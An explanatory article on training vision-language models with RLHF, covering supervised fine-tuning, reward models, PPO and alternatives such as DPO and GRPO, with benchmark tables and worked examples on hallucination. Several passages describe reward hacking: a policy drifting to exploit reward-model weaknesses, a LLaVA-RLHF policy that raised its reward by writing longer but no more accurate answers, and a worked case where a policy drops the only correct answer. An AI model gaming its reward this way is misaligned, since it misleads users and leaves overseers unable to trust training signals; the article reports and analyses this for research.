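# Applying RLHF to vision-language models: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, PPO and the methods that replace it

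## What a vision-language model is and what the three RLHF stages do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it for language models, which take in text and produce text. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training shifts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly.

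A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Researchers also call it a large multimodal model (LMM), a multimodal large language model (MLLM) or a large vision-language model (LVLM). It can describe a photograph, read a chart or answer questions about either. It can also describe, just as confidently, things that are not in the photograph, which is a large part of why researchers extended RLHF from language models to VLMs.

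### How a VLM answers a question about an image

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, a convenient model to learn from because its design is simple. It has a vision encoder, a connector and a language model.

When someone gives LLaVA a photograph of a motorcycle and a question about it, a network called the vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. LLaVA's encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each, so a picture of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The contents of these vectors depend on how CLIP was trained. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*). Training moved each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in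 the same batch. An encoder trained this way gets good at capturing whatever distinguishes one caption from another, but it is under much less pressure to capture details that captions seldom mention.

The language model cannot use these vectors as they stand, because it works with vectors that represent tokens (words or pieces of words). The connector, also called a projector, maps the one kind to the other. In LLaVA it is a single trainable matrix $W$:

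$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ is the set of vectors from the vision encoder and $H_v$ is the resulting set of "visual tokens", which have the same dimension as the language model's word vectors. The visual tokens come before the question, and the language model processes both as one sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats this arrangement as the minimal template for a VLM built around a language model. Other designs have more elaborate connectors. Flamingo, for instance, has extra attention layers through which the language model uses the image features while it processes the text.

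The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. Let $I$ be the image, $x$ the question and $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, with $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid I, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

The strongest recent models are less neatly divided into parts than LLaVA. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey with updates into August 2026, describes a move towards training one network on text and images together from the start, so that the separate connector shrinks or disappears. The formula above still applies to these models when they output text.

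### Fluent answers that the image does not support

The formula includes the image, the question and the words already written, but training determines how much each one affects the output. A language model trained on an enormous amount of text has learned that "the person riding the motorcycle is a" is usually followed by "man" or "woman", so it can produce either word without using the image.

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this. Three models were asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the photograph showed it parked at the side of a road with nobody on it. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman. LLaVA-SFT+, which has the same design but was trained on a mixture with more human-annotated examples, answered that the rider was a man. LLaVA-RLHF, the only one of the three that had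 also gone through RLHF, replied that the image did not give enough information because it showed only a parked motorcycle. It added that the rider could be a man, a woman or a non-binary person, and that one should not make assumptions about gender from appearance.

The third answer is clearly the best of the three, but it is still not very good. The correct answer is that nobody is riding the motorcycle. LLaVA-RLHF's answer comes close to this but then includes details about a rider who does not exist. Sun and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, so it shows what kind of change RLHF can make, but not how often.

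A hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support. Questions with a false premise reliably cause hallucinations. In another example from Sun and colleagues, LLaVA confirmed that the jam on a slice of bread was strawberry when the bread had no jam on it. Larger commercial models hallucinate too. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) includes a complaint from a tester in a trial with blind and low-vision users that the model very confidently named an item that was not on the menu. A user who cannot see the menu has no easy way to catch that error. According to Li and colleagues, hallucination is still pervasive.

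Sun and colleagues trace hallucination to two sources. The first is bad training data. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training dialogues from captions and object locations, without seeing the images, and some of the dialogues describe things that are not there. The second is imitation itself. Whoever writes an example answer does not know what the VLM can make out in the image, and if the answer names a detail that the vision encoder has lost, training on it teaches the model to guess. Cleaner data would remove only the first source, so the second is the better argument for trying something other than imitation.

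A model's response also depends on the text it has already written. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) describes a test on models that take sound as well as images. The researchers planned to reward answers whose margin (how strongly the model favours one option over another) flips when the relevant image or sound is swapped for a different one. They dropped the plan because the reward would always have been zero. Once the model had written its response, the margin depended far more on that text than on the image or sound. This is partly expected, since a model that has just written out its answer can read it back from its own text. But it means that an early mistake about the picture tends to persist to the end of the response.

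### The three stages, as researchers built them for text

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked out most of the RLHF method on a narrow task, summarising Reddit posts. They started with a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. They then asked people to pick the better of two summaries, trained a reward model on those choices, and optimised the summariser against the reward model. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

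Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. Their model, InstructGPT, gave the recipe the three-stage form that later work copies:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labellers write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and a pretrained model, one with no instruction tuning so far, learns to reproduce them token by token.
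2. Reward modelling. Labellers rank several answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A reward model learns from the rankings to give the preferred answer the higher score.
3. Reinforcement learning. The SFT model writes answers to 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update, makes high-scoring answers more likely.

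A team can repeat the second and third stages, with fresh comparisons of the improved model's answers.

Collecting comparisons between answers has advantages over collecting more example answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Stiennon and colleagues also objected that the training objective for imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as a slightly odd choice of word. A person comparing two answers can make that distinction by judging that the invented fact matters more.

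Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summarising a passage, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Answering a question about a photograph is a similar task, with the photograph in place of the passage. But GPT-3 had gone through none of the three stages, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from SFT.

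### The overall objective

The third stage seeks the model that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is a prompt from the collection of prompts $D$, and $y$ is an answer to it.
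- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, which is the model in training seen as a source of answers; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$.
- $r(x, y)$ is the score that the reward model gives the answer.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, here over prompts and, in the first term, over the answers that the policy itself writes.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model.
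- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part.
- $\beta$ is a number that the training team chooses, and it sets the price of that divergence.

The first term, the expected reward, is also used outside RLHF. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the algorithms in a family that includes PPO all maximise the same expected reward but differ in how they estimate it and how they control the updates. The second term, the KL penalty, is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from the SFT model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses, which is known as reward hacking. According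 to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding a term to preserve the model's ability to predict ordinary text, because RLHF had lowered its results on some public benchmarks.

A small calculation shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose that the motorcycle question had only three possible answers, with these invented probabilities and scores:

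| Answer | Reference model | Policy after training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rider is a man | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1 |
| The rider is a woman | 0.35 | 0.10 | −1 |
| Nobody is riding | 0.05 | 0.80 | +2 |

The reference model has an average score of −0.85 and no KL penalty. The trained policy scores 1.40, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 1.91. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.19 and the total is 1.21, well above the reference model's −0.85. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 3.83 and the total is −2.43, which is worse than leaving the reference model unchanged. The KL penalty discourages any change to the reference model's behavior, even when the change would stop a VLM from describing riders who aren't in the image.

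### The first VLMs trained with RLHF

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, was apparently trained with RLHF before LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues published in September 2023 and called the first large multimodal model trained this way. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V, dated 25 September 2023, the company finished training the model in 2022. OpenAI reports that it first trained the model to predict the next word on a large collection of text and images, then fine-tuned it with RLHF to produce answers that human trainers prefer.

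The card does not specify whether those trainers compared answers about images or only answers to text. According to the card, OpenAI also added image-and-text examples in post-training (the training after the pretraining stage) to strengthen refusals, for instance by replacing words in a harmful request with pictures, but the card does not link these examples to RLHF. OpenAI had therefore applied RLHF to a model with vision before LLaVA-RLHF appeared, but possibly only to its answers to text. Sun and colleagues can fairly claim the first open account of the full procedure with human comparisons of answers about images, published with code, data and the model.

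PPO is no longer the only option. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and Li and colleagues consider group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with rule-based rewards the strongest trend of 2025 and 2026.

### What the image changes

Sun and colleagues keep the same objective and add only the image, $I$, as an input. The policy becomes $\pi_\theta(y \mid I, x)$, the reward becomes $r(I, x, y)$, and the reference model also receives the image. However, including the image in the objective does not ensure that the model uses it.

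In a text task, the evidence for an answer is text, which a language model handles best. In an image task, some of the evidence is visual, and the language model receives only what the vision encoder and connector preserve of it. Li and colleagues conclude that the training reward must therefore separate answers based on the picture from answers that only sound plausible. For the motorcycle question, "a man" and "a woman" are both plausible, and only the photograph shows that both are wrong.

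There is also much less instruction data for VLMs than for text models. LLaVA trained on about 150,000 image dialogues, all synthetic, while Sun and colleagues count over 100 million examples in Flan, a collection of instruction data for text models. The collections have grown since those 2023 figures, but Li and colleagues still list the scarcity of high-quality training data among the main obstacles for VLMs. When RLHF begins, a VLM's language side has therefore usually had far more training than its connection to the image.

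The most awkward change concerns the judge, because it can score an answer about a picture without using the picture. This can be harmless when people have already put the relevant facts into words. When Sun and colleagues tested their models for hallucinations, the GPT-4 available to them could process only text, so they gave it the names of the objects in the image and a human-written correct answer. On answers from two VLMs, its judgments of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched human judgments 94% of the time.

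A reward model usually has no such help, and it may ignore the image even when it has one. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that removing the images from the training or testing of multimodal reward models hardly lowered their accuracy on comparisons similar to the training data. The models had learned shortcuts from the wording of the answers, and they did poorly on comparisons from other sources, where those shortcuts no longer worked. High accuracy on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a reward model uses the image.

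In the motorcycle example, a reward model that ignores the photograph might well score a direct reply above one that rejects the question. If it gives +1 to "a man" and to "a woman", and −1 to "nobody is riding", the reference model from the table gets an average reward of 0.90. A policy that never gives the true answer, and otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, gets 1.00. With $\beta = 0.1$, its KL penalty is only about 0.005, so the objective rises from 0.90 to about 0.995 when the policy drops the one correct answer.

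## Choosing the starting model

Teams usually build a reward model by adapting an existing checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) rather than training one from scratch. The reward model is therefore usually closely related to the VLM whose answers it scores, and the choice of starting model affects both the reward model and the policy.

### Four kinds of starting model

Every training stage has its own starting model, because it takes over the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. Some teams also go round more than once. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists SFT, RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (rewards that a program computes by checking the answer), and then an iterative update in which the model's own best answers become new fine-tuning data. Four kinds of starting model are common:

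| Starting model | What it supplies | What later stages must add |
|---|---|---|
| A language model joined to a vision encoder | Fluent text and image features, with no working link between them | A trained connector, then everything in the rows below |
| A pretrained VLM | Text that depends on the image | Following instructions, and a usable form of answer |
| An instruction-tuned VLM | Direct answers to requests about images | A preference for better answers, such as those with fewer hallucinations |
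| A VLM already trained to reason at length | Long worked solutions | Good open-ended conversation, without loss of the reasoning |

In *LoopVL*, Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026) took a model of about one billion parameters through most of this route. They trained their own language model on 75 billion tokens of text and joined it to an existing vision encoder through a connector with random weights. They first trained only the connector, on 330 million tokens of captioned images, then trained the connector and language model together on 49 billion tokens of image questions and answers. SFT used another 16.8 billion tokens, and the final stage, GRPO, used 6 million. The GRPO figure presumably excludes the answers the model generated during training, but the model had clearly learned most of what it could do with images before reinforcement learning began.

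Before the main connector training, Qian and colleagues replaced the image, kept the question and compared the model's responses. The same check would suit any starting model. If a model's answers stay the same whatever image it receives, preference training has very little visual ability to build on.

StepFun started with larger parts. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes joining Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, to a 1.8-billion-parameter vision encoder. The team chose an encoder variant optimised for language over one optimised for spatial detail because its features already matched text better and training converged better. They trained all the parts together on 1.2 trillion tokens. After SFT, they ran PPO for 600 iterations on problems with checkable answers, then for 300 iterations on human preferences. The RLHF stage, which used prompts with no checkable answer, therefore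 started from a model that already reasoned at length.

Further training does not necessarily improve a model's visual perception. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, compared base, SFT and reinforcement-learning checkpoints from three public model families. Average benchmark accuracy rose at each stage. They also counted only the questions that a model answered correctly with the real image and incorrectly with a black image of the same size, which removes questions that the model can answer from the text alone. Scores on this stricter measure did not rise steadily across the stages. A team choosing between checkpoints should probably use a similar measure, because average accuracy can rise through better reasoning alone.

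### One checkpoint, four models

RLHF with PPO needs four models, and in the standard recipe all four derive from the SFT checkpoint. For example, in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used their SFT model, IXC-2.5, as the policy's reference model. To make the reward model, they replaced IXC-2.5's final layer with one that outputs a single score, and trained the result on preference pairs. The critic, a network that predicts the remaining reward at each token, started as a copy of the reward model.

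Starting the reward model from the SFT model saves a lot of work, because the encoder and connector already relate images to text and only the preferences remain to be learned. But the reward model also starts out unable to detect anything in an image that the SFT model fails to detect.

Suppose that a vision encoder produces almost the same vectors for a fire hydrant with a yellow cap as for one with a red cap. Suppose too that 70% of the hydrants in the preference data have red caps, and that labellers always choose the answer with the right colour. The reward model cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart, so all it can learn is that "red" wins 70% of the time. The usual training loss, which turns win rates into differences in score, then puts "red" ahead by

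$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

on every hydrant, including those with yellow caps. The policy has the same blind spot and cannot correct the error. Reinforcement learning will make it say "red" more often, although every human label was correct, and more labels of the same kind would leave the gap at 0.85.

In early experiments with LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. They attributed this to a poor match between vision and language in the SFT model it was initialised from, and doubted that more preference data would fix it. One of their remedies was to initialise the reward model from a larger model in the same family, with 13 billion parameters (13B), while keeping the policy at 7B. The critic was initialised from the reward model, so it also had 13B parameters, and the four models together had 40B. To fit them on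 one GPU, the team used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The ablation, a set of runs that differ in one ingredient at a time, compares two sizes of reward model and two starting models. One starting model was trained on LLaVA's original SFT data, and the other on that data plus human-annotated examples. LLaVA-Bench rates answers against those of a text-only GPT-4. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and the highest rating for an answer is 6. MMBench has 2,974 multiple-choice questions.

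| Training of the 7B policy | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on original data | 81.0 | 1.3 | 38.7 |
| The same, then RLHF with a 7B reward model | 85.4 | 1.4 | 40.0 |
| SFT on extended data | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| The same, then RLHF with a 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| The same, then RLHF with a 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |

With the larger reward model, GPT-4 rated the policy's answers on LLaVA-Bench much higher, but the MMHal-Bench hallucination score did not change and MMBench fell slightly. The 13B model also received images of 336 by 336 pixels, about 70% more pixels than the 256 by 256 images given to the 7B model, so either change or both could have raised the LLaVA-Bench score. Sun and colleagues explain that during PPO the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, which were no more accurate. The MMHal-Bench score rose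 to 2.1 only when they gave the reward model written facts about the image, but they also added penalties for length and wrong answers in that run.

The choice of starting model made a larger difference on two of the three benchmarks. After RLHF, the policy whose starting model was trained on the original data still scored below the better SFT model on all three, including by 12 points on MMBench.

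Some newer pipelines use fewer models built from the same starting model. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor a critic. GRPO has no critic, and it needs no reward model either when a rule checks the answer, as in LoopVL. StepFun kept PPO but used GPT-OSS-120B, a text model from OpenAI, to verify answers to most checkable visual tasks. A text model can do this because it compares each answer with a reference answer and does not need to see the image.

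### The same preference data on three starting models

Comparisons between methods usually hold the starting model fixed, so they do not show how much the results depend on it. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained three VLMs (InternVL-1B and the 0.5B and 7B versions of LLaVA-OneVision) on the same dataset, using a variant of DPO called MM-DPO. The dataset has 120,000 preference pairs ranked by people, and its answers came mostly from much larger models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B.

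| Measure, before → after | InternVL-1B | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (LLaVA-Wild) | 73.8 → 75.8 | 74.6 → 79.2 | 90.7 → 97.9 |
| General knowledge (MMBench, Chinese) | 54.7 → 67.9 | 45.8 → 46.4 | 80.5 → 80.7 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench) | 75.2 → 77.1 | 57.7 → 60.2 | 62.3 → 69.3 |
| MMHal-Bench score | 3.02 → 3.10 | 3.33 → 3.42 | 3.22 → 4.08 |
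| Unsafe behaviour, average rate | 46.6% → 38.9% | 65.4% → 47.1% | 40.2% → 13.9% |

Almost all results improved across the three models, but by different amounts. InternVL-1B gained 13 points on a general-knowledge test on which the other two hardly changed, and the 7B model gained most on nearly everything else. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that unsafe behaviour fell by at least half, but by the averages in the table, this is true only of the 7B model, where it fell by 65%, compared with 28% for the 0.5B model and 17% for InternVL-1B. The 7B model's average score on MMHal-Bench rose by 0.86, but the share of its answers that contained a hallucination stayed at 38.54%, so the improvement must have come from something else that the rating rewards, such as informativeness.

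The best training recipe also differed between models. A common way to stabilise DPO is to add an SFT loss, an extra term that trains the model to reproduce the preferred answer. The team tried several weights for this term, including zero, and InternVL-1B did better without it. They attribute such differences mostly to the models' pretraining, which is plausible but untested. The three models differ in size, family and pretraining data, so the results can't show which of these was responsible.

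The same researchers also tested whether a VLM can improve by training on its own outputs, without answers from stronger models. They had LLaVA-OneVision 7B write eight answers to each question, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the resulting pairs. The results were far worse than with human-ranked answers from other models. On hard multiple-choice questions, the eight answers were sometimes all wrong, or even identical, which left no good answer to put in a preference pair. If attempts are independent, a model that is right 30% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in eight attempts 94% of the time, but a model that is right 2% of the time will do so only 15% of the time. The reward models were also weak outside the everyday photographs and conversations they were trained on.

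Zhang, Yu and colleagues concluded that self-improvement is currently unrealistic for small VLMs, meaning those below 7B, although their own experiment used a 7B model. Later work has shown otherwise for narrow tasks with reliable rewards. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on its own attempts at a card-arithmetic game, and its success rate rose from 1.56% to 81.25%. With 128 attempts per training step, the starting rate gives only about two successes per step, which was evidently enough. The 2025 experiment aimed for broad improvement across many kinds of question, which is harder, and it had a weak reward model, a problem that a self-scoring game avoids.

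### Which parts to freeze

A team also has to decide which parts of the starting model to freeze, or leave unchanged, during training. Teams usually freeze the vision encoder. Zhang, Yu and colleagues froze it throughout, for stability and efficiency. Zang and colleagues froze both the encoder and the connector when they trained their reward model, because the two already related images to text. StepFun trained the whole model in pretraining, then updated only the language model during PPO.

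Freezing the image encoder can save considerable computation. PPO typically makes several passes over each batch of answers, and a frozen encoder gives the same image features on every pass. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026), which trains robots with PPO, describes computing these features once and reusing them, so that $K$ passes need one run of the encoder instead of $K$. Training also skips the compute-heavy step of calculating updates to the encoder's weights. The same arithmetic applies to VLMs, although the robot in that paper is not one.

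Freezing the encoder may also protect what it has learned. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) compares frozen and trainable encoders on two 38B models, InternVL2.5 and InternVL3.0. Both models scored higher on average with the encoder frozen. The paper suggests that training on long chains of reasoning may disturb the match between vision and language.

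The drawback of freezing the encoder is that it can't learn to detect visual differences it misses. If it gives the same vectors for yellow and red caps, no reward can teach the language model to tell them apart.

### Whether reinforcement learning improves the vision encoder

Experiments since 2025 have given conflicting results on what happens when the encoder is free to change. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) report that preference training improves the encoder. They built VLMs from Qwen2.5 language models and SigLIP2 encoders, then further trained all the parameters of each VLM on the same 20,000 examples, using either SFT or DPO. They then detached the encoders and tested how well a simple classifier could recognise objects in photographs from their features. Encoders from the DPO models scored up to about two percentage points higher than those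 from the SFT models. With one of the encoders, the whole VLM scored 4.2 points higher on questions about charts and text in images, but improved only marginally on questions that depend mainly on knowledge.

Song and colleagues' title refers to reinforcement learning, but their main experiments use DPO, which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. DPO also had more information than SFT, because it used both answers in each pair while SFT used only the preferred one. Even so, preference training did change the vision encoders. Song and colleagues trained encoders this way with a small language model attached, then moved them into new VLMs, where an improved encoder outperformed a larger one from the same family. Preference training can therefore produce a better starting model.

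Zhang, Liao and colleagues found that the encoder changed much less under GRPO. At 11 points during training, they fitted small classifiers, called probes, to the outputs of different parts of the model to test how easily the relevant facts could be read from them. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, probe accuracy stayed between 66% and 69% for the encoder but rose from 81% to 92% for a middle layer of the language model. The language model also began to attend slightly more to the visual tokens. The researchers recovered part of the gain from training by adding a fixed bias towards those tokens in the untrained model.

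In the card game, probes on the encoder were at least 98% accurate from the start, while the model won fewer than 2% of its games. The encoder was capturing the cards, but the language model was failing to use them. A low probe score, however, does not prove that the encoder missed the information. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, the encoder's probe accuracy was 21–24%, while a middle layer of the language model began at 48%. The language model gets the image only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained the information in a form that the small probe could not read. Zhang, Liao and colleagues add that steady probe accuracy does not rule out changes inside the encoder.

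An experiment by Li, Li and Zhou supports the same conclusion. They froze the early, middle or late third of the language model's layers during reinforcement learning. Freezing the middle or late third removed most of the gains, while freezing the early third had much less effect.

These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the tasks differ. Song and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on varied images, including charts and documents, where fine visual detail decides which answer is better. In the games, the reward comes from good moves, and a model can improve a great deal by making better use of features it already has. Freezing the encoder is a reasonable default when the model's main weakness is reasoning or the use of visible evidence. When the model misses details that its encoder does not capture, the encoder has to be trained or replaced.

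### How far results on one model family carry over

Many of the recent findings come from Qwen models, though the models' names don't always show this. Zhang, Liao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-3B for their main experiments and found the same pattern when they repeated one of the four games on Qwen3-VL-4B, which shows that the result holds in a newer generation of the same family. STEP3-VL-10B, the VLMs of Song and colleagues and the 7B version of LLaVA-OneVision all combine a Qwen language model with a different vision encoder. If reinforcement learning acts mostly on the language model, tests on these models are not very independent. LoopVL, which has its own language model, is an exception among the 2026 reports, but it is a single small model.

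The clearest warning against freezing the vision encoder comes from work outside reinforcement learning. *VLM4VLA* (2026) compares VLMs fine-tuned to control robots with the encoder either frozen or trainable. Freezing hurt every model tested, possibly because the encoders had seen few scenes of the kind a robot meets. On the Calvin benchmark, it lowered the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from about 4.1 to 2.8, and that of PaliGemma, a VLM from another family, from about 3.5 to 0.5.

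## What supervised fine-tuning contributes before preference optimisation

For InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mainly taught a model that continued text to follow instructions. In VLM training, SFT is used for several things, and studies that disagree about its value have often tested it for different purposes.

### The loss

An SFT example consists of an image $I$, an instruction $x$ and a reference answer $y$. The model does not write an answer of its own during SFT. At each position it receives the image, the instruction and the reference answer up to that point, and training raises the probability of the next reference token. Qian and colleagues minimise an average over all $N$ answer tokens in a batch. The outer sum below runs over the examples in the batch, and the inner sum over the tokens of each answer:

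$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(I,\,x,\,y)} \; \sum_{t} \; -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid I, x, y_{<t})$$

The image and the instruction are only conditions here, and the model does not learn to predict them.

Suppose the reference answer is "Nobody is riding it", and the model gives these four words probabilities of 0.05, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is about (3.00 + 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.11) / 4 = 0.86, and the word "nobody" accounts for 87% of it. Training will therefore mostly make "nobody" more likely, which is what we want if the motorcycle has no rider. But the loss doesn't check the answer against the image, so if the annotator had written "A woman is riding it", training would have made that answer more likely instead.

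*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, treats SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on whether the model reproduces the example. The gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the parameters, makes the connection clear. With $y^*$ for the reference answer and $\pi_\theta$ for the model as a source of answers,

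$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid I, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y^* \mid I, x)}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid I, x)\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the sampled answer is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. SFT thus acts like reinforcement learning with a reward of zero for every answer except the reference, even correct answers in different words. The reward for an exact match is 2 if the model would have given that answer half the time, and 20 if it would have done so 5% of the time. The examples least like what the model would write therefore affect it most.

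### Four jobs under one name

SFT can strengthen the link between vision and language. In 2023, Sun and colleagues used it for this purpose, starting with LLaVA's trained connector and fine-tuning on conversations about images. Larger pipelines now do most of this work before SFT. ByteDance trained Seed1.5-VL on 3 trillion tokens before SFT, then froze the vision encoder during SFT.

Supervised fine-tuning also teaches the model the form of an answer. A program that checks answers must first find them, and it may not find one in a rambling response. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* also describes giving short-answer and long-reasoning examples different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question), which lets users switch long reasoning on or off.

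SFT can also make good answers frequent enough for reinforcement learning to find. Suppose a task has four steps, such as deciding where to look, calling an image-cropping tool, reading the result and answering. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently, it completes all four in only 0.8% of attempts, and a batch of eight attempts contains at least one success about 6% of the time. If SFT raises the rate for each step to 90%, a single attempt succeeds 66% of the time. ByteDance's team used the SFT model to select maths and science questions for reinforcement learning. The model answered each question 16 times, and the team dropped questions it never got right or got right more than 75% of the time.

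Researchers usually call a round of SFT for this purpose a cold start, especially when the examples are long worked solutions. However, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026) uses the term for the opposite, starting GRPO without prior SFT.

Finally, SFT usually supplies the reference model for the KL penalty, although some pipelines barely apply the penalty. Seed1.5-VL sets its coefficient to 0.00001 on general prompts and to zero on prompts with checkable answers, where the SFT model serves only as the starting point.

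### What better examples did for LLaVA

Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-SFT+ on 98,000 of LLaVA's synthetic conversations and held back another 60,000 for the stages after SFT. They added examples from three human-annotated datasets: 83,000 yes/no questions from VQA-v2, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and 23,000 captions from Flickr30k that tie phrases to parts of the image.

They also tested each added dataset by itself on the 7B model. The table includes POPE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the image.

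| SFT data | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA conversations | 38.7 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| With VQA-v2 | 42.9 | 82.0 | 30.4 | 2.0 |
| With A-OKVQA | 48.5 | 79.8 | 34.7 | 1.1 |
| With Flickr30k | 37.8 | 77.6 | 46.6 | 1.5 |
| With all three | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |

Much of the gain seems to come from training on questions in the same format as the test. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions and helped most on MMBench, which is also multiple-choice. VQA-v2 supplied yes/no questions and helped most on POPE, which also uses them. POPE's F1 score combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it finds. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always says "yes" gets 66.7, which makes LLaVA's 76.0 less impressive than it looks. LLaVA said "yes" 77% of the time, and LLaVA-SFT+ 47%.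 The new data did more than shift this bias, as accuracy on POPE's hardest questions also rose from 62.7% to 80.2%.

The LLaVA-Bench scores are harder to explain. They suggest that adding one narrow dataset can badly damage open-ended answers, which this benchmark rates, but the experiment does not identify why. Short training answers may have made the model too terse. That would fit the VQA-v2 run, which has the lowest score on LLaVA-Bench and the highest on MMHal-Bench, where Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can do well. It does not readily explain the A-OKVQA run, because conversations made up 86% of the examples in that run and only 45% in the full mixture, yet the full mixture scored far higher. Sun and colleagues credit Flickr30k with improving LLaVA-Bench, although by their own figures the score fell from 81.0 to 46.6. They did not tune the proportions of the mixture.

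### How SFT can teach hallucination

Sun and colleagues find two causes of hallucination in SFT: synthetic examples that describe things not in the image, and annotators who do not know what the model can see.

Some evidence supports the first cause. With the extended data, the share of MMHal-Bench answers containing a hallucination fell from 76% to 67% for the 7B model and from 84% to 55% for the 13B model. The 13B drop probably exaggerates the benefit, because Sun and colleagues chose the benchmark's questions to make the original 13B LLaVA hallucinate. Removing suspect examples helped less than adding good ones. When Sun and colleagues used a reward model to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's data, the LLaVA-Bench score rose by less than one point and the other benchmark scores hardly changed. They suggest that the reward model was too weak to identify the bad examples, or that SFT gives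 a model no signal that its own statements are wrong.

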